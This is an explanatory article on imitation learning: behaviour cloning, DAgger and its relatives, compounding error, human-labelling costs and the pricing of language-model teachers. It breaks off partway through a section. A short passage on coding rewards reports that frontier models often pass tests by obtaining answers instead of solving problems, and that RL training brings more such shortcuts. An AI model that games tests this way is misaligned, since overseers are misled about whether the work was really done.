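# Imitation learning with language models as the demonstrators, and the return of older imitation methods

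## Learning by imitation: the basic ideas

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying someone or something that can already do it. The system that learns is the student, and whatever it copies is the teacher (researchers also use "expert", "demonstrator" or "oracle"). A teacher may be a person at a steering wheel, a hand-written control program or another trained model. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists applications including self-driving cars, helicopter flight, video games and text generation.

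### States, actions and policies

Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network, ALVINN, to drive a converted Chevy van by imitating a human driver. As *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes, the network receives a camera picture shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and its 30 output units represent steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A person drives the van for a few minutes, and the network learns to produce the person's steering direction from the current picture.

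The picture the student sees before it acts is the *state*, and the steering direction it chooses is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The probabilities in any one state add up to 1. On a straight road, a sensible policy puts nearly all its probability on "straight ahead" and the directions close to it. At a fork, it might split the probability between left and right. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is the record of one complete drive as alternating pictures and steering directions. The number of steps in it is the *horizon*. ALVINN handled 25 pictures a second, so one minute of driving has a horizon of 1,500.

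Strictly, a picture of the road is only part of the state, since it leaves out whatever lies behind the next bend. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to treat what the student can see as the state and add some of the recent past where that leaves out too much. Language models extend this approach about as far as possible, because their state is the whole history.

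### The same words for a language model

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, spell out the translation. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, the action is the next token, and the set of possible actions is the model's vocabulary. The policy needs no construction, because a language model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

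$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before the $t$-th. In one respect this is simpler than driving. A van may skid, but a chosen token always has the same effect: it joins the end of the text.

That changes when the model works as an agent, calling tools and reading what comes back. Here it is more natural to count a whole turn as the action. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define an action as everything the model writes in one turn, which may include some reasoning and a call to a tool, such as a command that opens a file or runs the tests. The environment carries out the call and returns an observation $o_t$. The state at turn $t$ is then the task plus all earlier turns and observations:

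$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

The rollout ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches its turn limit. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, mention runs of up to 80 turns for fixing a bug in a codebase. The horizon of such a run is much longer when counted in tokens than in turns, so any claim about how well a method handles long horizons depends on the unit. The unit also determines whether a teacher must supply one token or a full turn of reasoning and code when asked for the next action.

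### Why imitate instead of writing a reward

The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the student makes its own attempts and a numerical score, the reward, measures how well each went. Somebody has to write the reward function that computes this score. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and doesn't change lanes too often. A reward function would need a weight for each of these aims to set exactly how they trade off against each other. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could choose those weights with any confidence. They point out that people teach teenagers to drive by showing them how, rather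 than by reciting a reward function.

Many smaller skills are also easier to demonstrate than to define, such as how firmly to grip a wet cup (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*). Lin and colleagues observe that a good translation is hard to define word by word, while "translate as this expert translates" is a clear instruction.

Programming seems to be an exception because a test suite already provides a reward, but a model can pass the tests without solving the problem. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that on hard problems frontier models often pass the tests by obtaining the answer instead of working it out. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, associates RL training with more shortcuts of this kind.

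Imitation also spares the student the search for good behaviour. An RL student has to find a success by trial and error before the reward can reinforce it, which is slow when successes are rare and dangerous when the student is driving a real van. The drawback is that the student aims only to match the teacher. Foster and colleagues define the goal of imitation as doing nearly as well as the teacher, without assuming that the teacher is good. Human drivers overshoot turns and hesitate, and a student that copies them faithfully will learn to do that too.

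### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to imitate is to collect the teacher's rollouts, split them into pairs of state and action, and train the student to predict the action from the state. This is called *behaviour cloning*, and it is a form of supervised learning in which the teacher's action is the label.

The usual measure of error follows from one question: how probable would all the teacher's choices have been if the student had been making them? If one treats the $M$ pairs as independent, the answer is a product of $M$ probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum, and a minus sign turns the quantity into something to make small. Averaged over the pairs, that is the *log-loss*:

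$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's adjustable parameters. A pair adds nothing to the sum if the student gives the teacher's action a probability of 1. With natural logarithms, the pair adds about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 at 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01, so the loss is largest when the student gives the teacher's action a very low probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to lower the loss, using a small batch of pairs for each step. For continuous actions, such as an exact steering angle, the loss commonly uses the squared distance between the student's action and the teacher's instead of the logarithm.

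For language models the formula carries over unchanged. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-loss of a turn is the sum of the log-losses of its tokens:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = -\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid s_t, a_{t,<j})$$

The summed loss on a fixed set of teacher rollouts is the same whether we divide them into tokens or turns. For agents, the training code leaves tokens from the environment out of the loss so that the student doesn't learn to imitate text such as the output of a test run.

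Practitioners mostly call this procedure supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on teacher text. Lin and colleagues make the connection for machine translation, where it is called sequence-level distillation. A large model translates every sentence in the training set, and a small one minimises the log-loss on those translations, which is behaviour cloning with a model as the teacher. Training on human translations instead is also behaviour cloning, with people as the teachers.

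### How small mistakes grow

The independence assumption in that derivation is false because, when a student steers, its actions affect what it sees next, whereas a system that labels photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) starts from this problem, since the standard guarantees of supervised learning assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

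Pomerleau had already met this problem in practice. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the training pictures all show the road from the middle. Sooner or later the network steers slightly wrong, whether because the training set was too small, the camera was noisy or the wheels responded late. The van is now a little to the left, and the camera takes a picture unlike any recorded from the driver. The network was not trained on what to do there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the picture after that will be even less like the training pictures. The difference between the states seen in training and those the student meets when acting on its own is called *covariate shift* ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input). The resulting build-up of mistakes, in which each makes the next more likely, is called *compounding error*. The training loss does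 not measure either, because it averages only over the teacher's states.

Covariate shift can also arise without any mistake by the student. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in the direction it was trained on but swerved when driving the other way, because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

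In text generation, the same problem is called exposure bias. During training, the student predicts each token from text the teacher wrote, but in use it predicts from its own text, including any odd word choices, which it can't undo. Lauffer and colleagues note that agents face this problem in two ways. If a student looks for a bug in the wrong file and edits it, the codebase enters a state that never appeared in the teacher's runs, and the student must choose its next turn based on a history that includes its own mistaken reasoning.

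The harm from a mistake depends on whether it can be repaired. A slip does little harm if a good driver could take over and return the van to its lane within a second or two, but one that puts the van in a ditch ruins the rest of the rollout. Researchers also disagree about how far compounding error is an inherent weakness of cloning. Foster and colleagues accept that people have often observed it in practice, but argue that theorists have overstated the gap between cloning and competing methods.

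Pomerleau's own remedy was to use software to shift and rotate each camera picture, making 14 more that showed the road as it would look from a van that had strayed. Simple geometry gave the steering direction that would bring the van back, so the training data covered states that the driver never reached. Text has no equivalent formula for computing the correction. After a mistaken edit to a codebase, for example, the obvious way to find the right next turn is to ask the teacher.

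### Fixed demonstrations, live teachers and rewards

Imitation methods fall into two families, depending on whether the student can ask the teacher what to do. In *offline* imitation, the student learns from a fixed set of the teacher's rollouts; behaviour cloning is the standard case. In *online* imitation, the student acts, and the teacher states what it would have done in each state the student reached. If the student is driving a van and drifts left, for example, the record gains a picture from the left side of the road with the teacher's correction attached. The best-known online algorithm is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), introduced by Ross and colleagues in 2011, which retrains the student on all the teacher's answers gathered so far.

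A second form of online imitation, on-policy distillation, has become common with language models. The student writes the text, and the teacher scores it by assigning a probability to each token, rather than writing its own continuation. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities. A *black-box teacher*, which returns only text, can supply DAgger's labels but not these scores.

| Method | Who acts during training | Who labels, and with what | How dense the feedback is |
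|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (SFT on teacher text) | Teacher | Teacher, with its own actions | Every step |
| DAgger | Student, sometimes in alternation with the teacher | Teacher, with the action it would have taken | Every step |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher, with a score for each of the student's tokens | Every token |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | A reward, such as whether the tests pass | Often once per rollout |

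Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares these methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, where you play your own games but learn only whether you won each one. Cloning is like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a beginner will seldom reach. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades every move you make. The comparison can be extended to DAgger, which would be like having a coach who tells you which move to play instead of grading yours.

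Li and colleagues put the same comparison into one formula. Leaving aside an optional penalty on large changes, each method adjusts the student to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a}\big[\, w(s,a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big]$$

where $p_s$ is the source of the states, $p_a$ the source of the actions, and $w$ a weight that tells the student how strongly to favour an action, or, when negative, to avoid it. Cloning takes states and actions from the teacher and sets every weight to 1, which gives back the log-loss with its sign reversed. DAgger changes only the source of the states. In reinforcement learning both states and actions come from the student, and the weight is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the student's average from that state. On-policy distillation also uses the student's states and actions, but its weight is the logarithm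 of the teacher's probability for the action divided by the student's. That is positive where the teacher finds a token likelier than the student did.

When training uses the student's own states, a weak student may reach hopeless positions so early that the teacher's advice there is of little use. Some versions of DAgger therefore let the teacher take some of the turns at first. Reinforcement learning instead stalls when every attempt at a task fails, because the reward then doesn't distinguish one attempt from another.

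Cost was long a major factor in choosing between offline imitation and methods that query a teacher during training. Foster and colleagues note that access to a teacher during training is often expensive or impossible to arrange, and that offline imitation has remained the dominant practice. A language model can now serve as the teacher for a small fee. If queries become cheap, which of these methods should one use, and what can't be achieved with any number of queries?

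## The 2011 DAgger experiments and the problem of the costly expert

### Why the horizon enters twice

By the time Ross and colleagues published DAgger in 2011, theory could already put a number on the worst that compounding error can do. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of running a policy for $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. A step off the road might cost 1, for example, and a step on it 0. Suppose that in the states the teacher visits, a cloned student disagrees with the teacher with probability $\epsilon$. Then

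$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The student has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about $\epsilon$. In the worst case, it then incurs the maximum loss on every remaining step, and there may be nearly $T$ of them. This was the main argument for DAgger at the time, but theorists have since revised the account, as a later section explains.

The paper's first footnote gives an exact count for one bad case, which Kääriäinen constructed in 2006. A student predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own last output as an input. If its error rate is $\epsilon$ when that input is correct, the expected number of mistakes over the whole sequence can be

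$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This formula arises, for example, when the student tracks whether a switch is on or off by updating its previous answer. After one slip, every answer is wrong until a second slip corrects the error. The student is therefore wrong at step $t$ if it has slipped an odd number of times, which has probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-(1-2\epsilon)^t)$, and summing these probabilities over the steps gives the formula.

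With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives $50 - 21.75 + 0.5$, or about 29 mistakes. If errors did not compound, the student would make $T\epsilon = 1$ mistake. By the hundredth step the student is wrong 43% of the time, which is close to guessing. The general bound is useless at these values because it allows 100 extra mistakes in 100 steps. The quadratic growth is visible when errors are rarer. At $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the formula gives about 0.5 mistakes for 100 steps and about 2 for 200.

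### Recoverability

A better bound holds if $\epsilon$ measures disagreement in the states that the student itself reaches:

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\epsilon$$

The quantity $u$ is the most that any single action by the student can add to the total cost if the teacher controls the rest of the run. When a good driver can soon correct the mistake, $u$ is small and doesn't depend on the length of the drive, but when the mistake puts the car in a ditch, $u$ can be as large as $T$. In the lecture slides *Learning by Cheating*, Bagnell calls the favourable case *recoverability*.

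The proof replaces the teacher with the student one step at a time. It starts with a run in which the teacher takes every step, then lets the student take the first step, then the first two, and so on until the student takes all $T$. Each run differs from the previous one in a single action. The student and teacher disagree about that action with probability $\epsilon$ (averaged over the steps), and a disagreement adds at most $u$ to the total cost, so the $T$ replacements add at most $uT\epsilon$. With $T = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $u = 5$, the student's total cost is at most 5 higher than the teacher's.

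When $u = T$, one mistake can ruin everything that follows and the bound is $T^2\epsilon$ again, so this argument shows no gain from training on the student's states. The two bounds also use different values of $\epsilon$, and comparing them hides the possibility that the student finds it harder to match the teacher in states it reaches by mistake than in states the teacher visits.

### DAgger line by line

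DAgger is a way to make $\epsilon$ small in the states the student visits. In the paper's notation, $\pi^*$ is the teacher and $\hat\pi_i$ is the student in round $i$.

1. Start with an empty dataset $D$ and any student $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, form the acting policy $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step, a weighted coin gives control to the teacher with probability $\beta_i$ and to the student otherwise.
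3. Run $\pi_i$ for one or more rollouts of $T$ steps.
4. For every state in those rollouts, record the action the teacher would take there, whichever of the two was in control.
5. Add these pairs to $D$ and keep all the old ones.
6. Train the next student, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole of $D$ by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After $N$ rounds, return the student that did best on validation data.

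Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the teacher chooses every action in the first round and the second student is a behaviour clone. After that, the simplest schedule sets $\beta$ to 0. Another multiplies $\beta$ by a constant $p$ each round, so that the teacher still chooses some of the actions while the student is weak. The theory requires only that the average of the $\beta_i$ go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

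The proof relies on keeping the old data, because training on all of it amounts to Follow-the-Leader, the online-learning strategy of choosing the policy that would have done best over all rounds so far. For suitable losses, this strategy has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss of that best policy on the states from all $N$ rounds. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one student in the sequence has a task cost no higher than the teacher's plus $uT\epsilon_N$ and a constant.

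This result assumes unlimited rollouts in each round and a strongly convex loss. Linear models with a penalty on large weights meet the second condition, but deep networks do not. With only a few rollouts per round, the proven bound on the number of rounds grows with $u^2T^2$, although Ross and colleagues expected a finer analysis to bring it closer to $T$. Ignoring constants, the bound for a task of 1,000 steps is a million rounds of labelling, even with $u = 1$.

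### Three experiments with three kinds of teacher

Ross and colleagues first had a person steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space, where a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and the student, a linear controller, set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labels. In practice 20 rounds were enough, which at five labels a second comes to about 67 minutes of labelling.

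More demonstrations did not help cloning at all, because good laps are much alike and none of them shows how to recover from the edge of the track. With DAgger, the student almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of training, and it never did after 15.

The second game was Super Mario Bros., in which the student controlled four buttons based on what was on screen around Mario. The teacher was a planning program that read the game's internal state and simulated the consequences of each move exactly. It could supply as many labels as needed, and the experiment used 5,000 a round for 20 rounds. A person playing at the same rate would have needed more than five hours to provide them.

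Cloning again stopped improving as demonstrations accumulated. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its clone never learned what to do when Mario was already pressed against one, and it often got stuck there. On stages averaging 4,200 to 4,300 units, DAgger's student travelled an average of 2,980 units when the teacher acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when $\beta$, the teacher's share of the steps, halved each round. With a slower schedule, $\beta_i = 0.9^{i-1}$, the teacher still took about 14% of the steps in round 20, and the student was still improving when the experiment ended.

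In the third experiment, the correct labels served as the teacher. The student had to read about 6,600 handwritten words letter by letter, with its previous prediction as an extra input. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% of the letters right. Cloning, which always saw the correct previous letter during training, reached 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the student's own previous guesses, reached 85.5%. The gain is small, as one might expect, since a mistake corrupts only one of many inputs for the next letter and doesn't affect its image.

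Only the kart experiment took up a person's time. The results therefore show that DAgger works when answers are available, but they provide little evidence about whether people can supply those answers well.

### SEARN, SMILe and AggreVaTe

DAgger had two relatives before it, and a third followed in 2014. They differ most in what they require of the teacher.

*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) describes SEARN, an algorithm for tasks such as labelling the words of a sentence. SEARN starts from a teacher computed from the training labels. At each position the current policy reaches, SEARN tries every possible action, completes the output with the current policy and records the loss. It then trains a new classifier to prefer the actions with low loss and mixes it into the policy with a small weight. For an eight-letter word with 26 choices per letter, this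 takes 208 completions in each round. The teacher must give the best next choice from any partial output, including one that already contains errors, which is trivial for a program that has the correct labels. According to *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009), SEARN's guarantee calls for a mixing weight of $1/T^3$ and up to $2T^3\ln T$ rounds, or more than nine million for a sequence of 100 items.

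SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), from a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell, needs only the teacher's action in each state, as DAgger does. It begins with a policy that always consults the teacher, and each round it shifts a little probability to a newly trained student. The final policy is a random mixture of all the students, including the poor early ones. With this mixture driving, the kart still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

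DAgger and SMILe treat every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a road along a cliff. Once a car has gone over the edge, the teacher's advice is simply to go straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a student could achieve excellent agreement by driving off at once. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), works with consequences instead:

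1. Run the student up to a random step $t$.
2. Try some action $a$ there.
3. Let the teacher finish the task, and record the total cost $\hat Q$ from step $t$ onwards.
4. Add the state, the time, the action and this cost to the dataset, and train the next student to choose actions with a low expected cost.

SEARN as published judges an action by how well the current policy would finish the task after it, whereas AggreVaTe judges it by how well the teacher would. In practice, SEARN's users had mostly used the teacher as a shortcut already, and the 2014 analysis gave them a justification.

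This richer information takes much more of the teacher's effort to collect. DAgger gets $T$ labels from a run, while AggreVaTe gets only one, and the teacher has to drive half the course on average to produce it. Ross and Bagnell call this impractical in many settings and suggest training with DAgger first, then refining with AggreVaTe. They also describe a case where AggreVaTe fails. If the teacher can drive a narrow cliff road that no available student can manage, the recorded costs for that road will be low, and the student will choose it over a longer, safe one.

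### Why people label badly when they are not driving

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, moved DAgger from simulation to a real 420-gram drone and trained it to avoid trees. The drone flew more than 3 km through forest and avoided over 680 trees. But after the first round of training, the pilot's joystick no longer steered the drone. The learned controller flew it while the computer recorded what the pilot would have done.

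Under these conditions, pilots could easily choose left or right but struggled to judge how far to turn. They normally correct a turn by watching its effect, and without that feedback they turned too hard, which the student then copied. To help, the team drew a line on the video showing roughly where each command would have sent the drone. The pilot also lagged behind because he was reacting to manoeuvres he hadn't planned, so the team collected the labels afterwards from video replayed at a third of its speed, which tripled the labelling time. Because DAgger needs labels for whatever situations the student gets into, including crashes, the pilot also had to be ready to take control.

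Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that when control switches rapidly between the driver and the student, the steering feels delayed, and drivers change their behaviour to compensate. In their simulated driving task, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the student's share of control grew. They suspected that worse labels were the cause, but did not measure label quality.

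Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested the problem more directly. Ten students at Berkeley each taught two versions of a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. For one version, they gave 60 demonstrations with a game controller. For the other, they gave 20 demonstrations and then DAgger-style labels for 40 of the robot's own attempts, which they drew with a mouse on half-speed video. The robots succeeded about 60% of the time after demonstrations alone and 40% with DAgger.

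Five of the participants then tried to reproduce their own demonstrations through the labelling screen. Their labels correlated with their original actions at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement. This was a small pilot study with a single task and two rounds of DAgger, and the robot's mistakes also led to states that were harder to learn from. Still, random labelling errors are unlikely to be the whole problem. When Laskey and colleagues scrambled labels with probability 0.3 in a simulated grid world, both methods still reached the teacher's level, given more data. Labels that all err in the same direction, such as the drone pilot's excessive turns, don't average out with more data.

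### Rationing the teacher's attention

Several variants of DAgger are designed to query the expert less. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) measure an algorithm's efficiency by its number of queries, which for DAgger equals the number of states collected. They add that constant labelling soon exhausts a person. Their SafeDAgger trains a second, smaller network to predict whether the student's steering will differ from the teacher's by more than a set threshold. If so, the teacher drives, and only those states enter the dataset.

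In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger's student drove without fault after three rounds of 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 new labels, while DAgger improved much more slowly with the same number of labels drawn at random from its own runs. But the teacher was a hand-written program, so the experiment measured the savings in queries without testing how awkward it is to query a human expert.

In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a person watches the student, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and keeps sole control until it is safe again. The method adds data only during these recoveries, when the driver feels the car respond normally. In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger student had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger student had one collision and left the road once, while the clone had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn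 that so few test drives prove little. The method also requires someone to watch the student constantly.

Counting queries misses the cost of interruption. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the burden on the teacher as

$$B = L \cdot C + D$$

where $C$ is the number of switches of control in either direction, $L$ the time each switch takes, and $D$ the number of actions the teacher performs. Ten interventions of two actions each cost $20L + 20$, while two interventions of ten actions cost $4L + 20$. If a supervisor needs the time of 30 actions to walk over to the robot, that is 620 against 140 for the same amount of teaching.

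LazyDAgger therefore returns control to the student only when the gap between the student's proposed action and the teacher's falls well below the threshold that triggered the takeover, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth. It also adds noise to the teacher's actions to show the student more situations. On three simulated walking and running tasks, it needed 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger and 88% fewer teacher actions than DAgger. The teacher in those simulations was again a program, this time trained by reinforcement learning.

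*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the user set a budget for how often the student requests the teacher's help, such as on 1% of steps. The student requests help when several copies of it disagree about what to do, which is a sign that the state is new, or when a learned estimate gives it a poor chance of finishing the task. The second condition catches states that are familiar but delicate, such as threading a ring over a peg. The paper compares the methods on that task, with a human teacher at a keyboard.

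| Method | Who or what starts a takeover | Takeovers per episode | Human actions per episode | Successes without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nobody | None | None | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted disagreement, with a stricter test for handing back | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | The human | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
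| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk of failure | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

The counts come from successful training episodes, and cloning received extra demonstrations to make up for the missing interventions. SafeDAgger did no better than cloning here, although it interrupted the human most often. ThriftyDAgger did best, but the human also performed about twice as many actions per episode as with HG-DAgger, so some of its lead may come from more teaching rather than better timing.

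A second experiment is more favourable to ThriftyDAgger. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. When using the three methods that request help, they also played a memory game between requests. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, against 5.1 with either LazyDAgger or HG-DAgger, and ThriftyDAgger needed fewer human actions than any other method. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the learned trigger with a computed boundary around the states the teacher normally visits.

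### Why cloning remained the usual choice

These methods reduce the teacher's work but still need a teacher available while the student trains, whereas a set of demonstrations can be collected once and used to train any number of students. Larger models also weakened the case for querying the teacher. In Laskey and colleagues' grid world, DAgger clearly beat cloning when the student was a linear model too simple to represent the teacher. With deep decision trees that could represent it, the two methods learned equally fast. If enough data can push $\epsilon$ close to zero, $T^2\epsilon$ is small too, and DAgger can improve little on cloning.

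In his slides, Bagnell, a co-inventor of DAgger, grants that cloning often works fine and is standard in language processing. His example of how it can still go wrong is a classifier that decides when a self-driving car should change lanes. The classifier was 99% accurate on human driving, largely because it had learned to repeat its previous decision, and it would not abandon a lane change once it had begun one.

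Bagnell notes that it can be hard to get human teachers to do the task well, produce enough data, or say how good each action is. Robotics researchers have addressed this by making a computer the teacher, as the Mario experiment did. They build a simulator, find a good policy in it by planning or reinforcement learning, and use that policy to correct the student as often as necessary. This works for walking robots and racing cars because a program can simulate their physics. It didn't help with translating a paragraph or repairing a codebase, where for a long time only a person could continue from a student's half-finished attempt.

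## What it costs to query a language model, and who may do so

A language model can take over a translation or a bug fix that a student has left half done, which used to require a person. Companies sell this ability through an API, a service that other programs call over the internet, and charge by the token. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's newest models cost 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens, down from 10 and 50 for the previous versions. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the same prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI charges 10 cents and 50 cents for its small model, GPT-6 Luna.

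### How fast the price has fallen

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated how quickly the price of a given level of ability has fallen. List prices alone don't show this because the models keep changing, so Epoch AI took a score on a benchmark, found the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price. Across six benchmarks, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

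The data behind that last figure run from GPT-4 in March 2023, at 37.50 dollars per million tokens (an average that gives input three times the weight of output), to Microsoft's Phi 4 in December 2024, at 12 cents. The price fell 312-fold in 21 months. Those two endpoints alone imply a fall of about 27-fold a year, and the fitted line is steeper. The highest rates deserve more caution because they come from short periods. For models at the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same questions, Epoch AI's rate is 400-fold a year, but it is based on four models released within eight months, during which the price fell 33-fold.

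Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at a much slower fall of about 5 to 10 times a year. They priced the whole benchmark run instead of the single token, multiplying the tokens each model used by what those tokens cost, and then fitted

$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} + \beta_2 t$$

where $Y$ is the model's score, $t$ is time in years, and $\beta_2$ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a fixed score. Counting whole runs matters because reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can be cheap per token and expensive per question. Epoch AI left reasoning models out for this reason. The MIT group also used a later period, April 2024 to November 2025, and nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

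The results vary by task. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions and 11.7 on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs in codebases, the estimated factor was 4.7 a year, with a 90% interval from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means a rise, so the price may have gone up. That estimate rests on 13 data points, and SWE-bench Verified is the benchmark closest to the long agent tasks on which a student would most need a teacher.

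*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives a third figure, a roughly 600-fold fall in price between two models of different ability. OpenAI charged 60 dollars per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. This averages to a fall of only about 4 times a year, which understates the fall at fixed ability because Gemini 2.0 Flash is a far better model than GPT-3.

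Du also sorted models into tiers and found that prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one, while flagship prices followed no clear trend. But the tiers are partly defined by price. A flagship costs more than 5 dollars per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls below that leaves the tier and can't lower the tier's average.

Prices changed quickly again in 2026. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, reports that OpenAI's Luna models went from 1 dollar per million input tokens in June to 10 cents in September. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates that performance at the level of a flagship from 2 to 12 months earlier costs about 20% of the flagship token price. But a cheaper model can still be much weaker at some tasks. In the same paper's comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna beat GPT-5.5, a flagship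 eleven weeks older, on 9 of 23 benchmarks, but scored 41.3% against 81.5% on a test of recall from long texts. A model with such weak recall is poorly suited to advising an agent forty turns into a run.

### Why the bill for the best teacher need not fall

The price of any fixed level of ability was falling, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once. In their example, if the price of inference falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the best score costs 10 times as much as before.

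In September 2026, Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored text by 75% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the cost per task still rose from $3.14 to $3.69, because the newer model's answers and reasoning cost more.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that new abilities can be expensive to use at first, but that the expense probably won't last because the price of a fixed ability falls so fast. A developer who wants a small model to match last year's flagship can therefore wait for the teacher to get cheaper, but one training a model close to the frontier needs an even better teacher and has to pay the rising price of the best models.

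### Demonstrations, scores and judgements

A teacher's answer can take three forms, which differ in price and in what the student can learn from them.

A *written demonstration* is an action or a whole run written by the teacher. Cloning and DAgger use demonstrations, and any model that returns text can supply them. The teacher generates every token, so each one is billed at the output price. A demonstration shows one thing the teacher would do, but not how close the alternatives came to being chosen.

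A *score* is the probability the teacher gives to each token of the student's text, so scoring requires a teacher whose probabilities are visible. Because the text is already written, the teacher can compute the probabilities at all positions in a single pass, which is one reason on-policy distillation saves compute.

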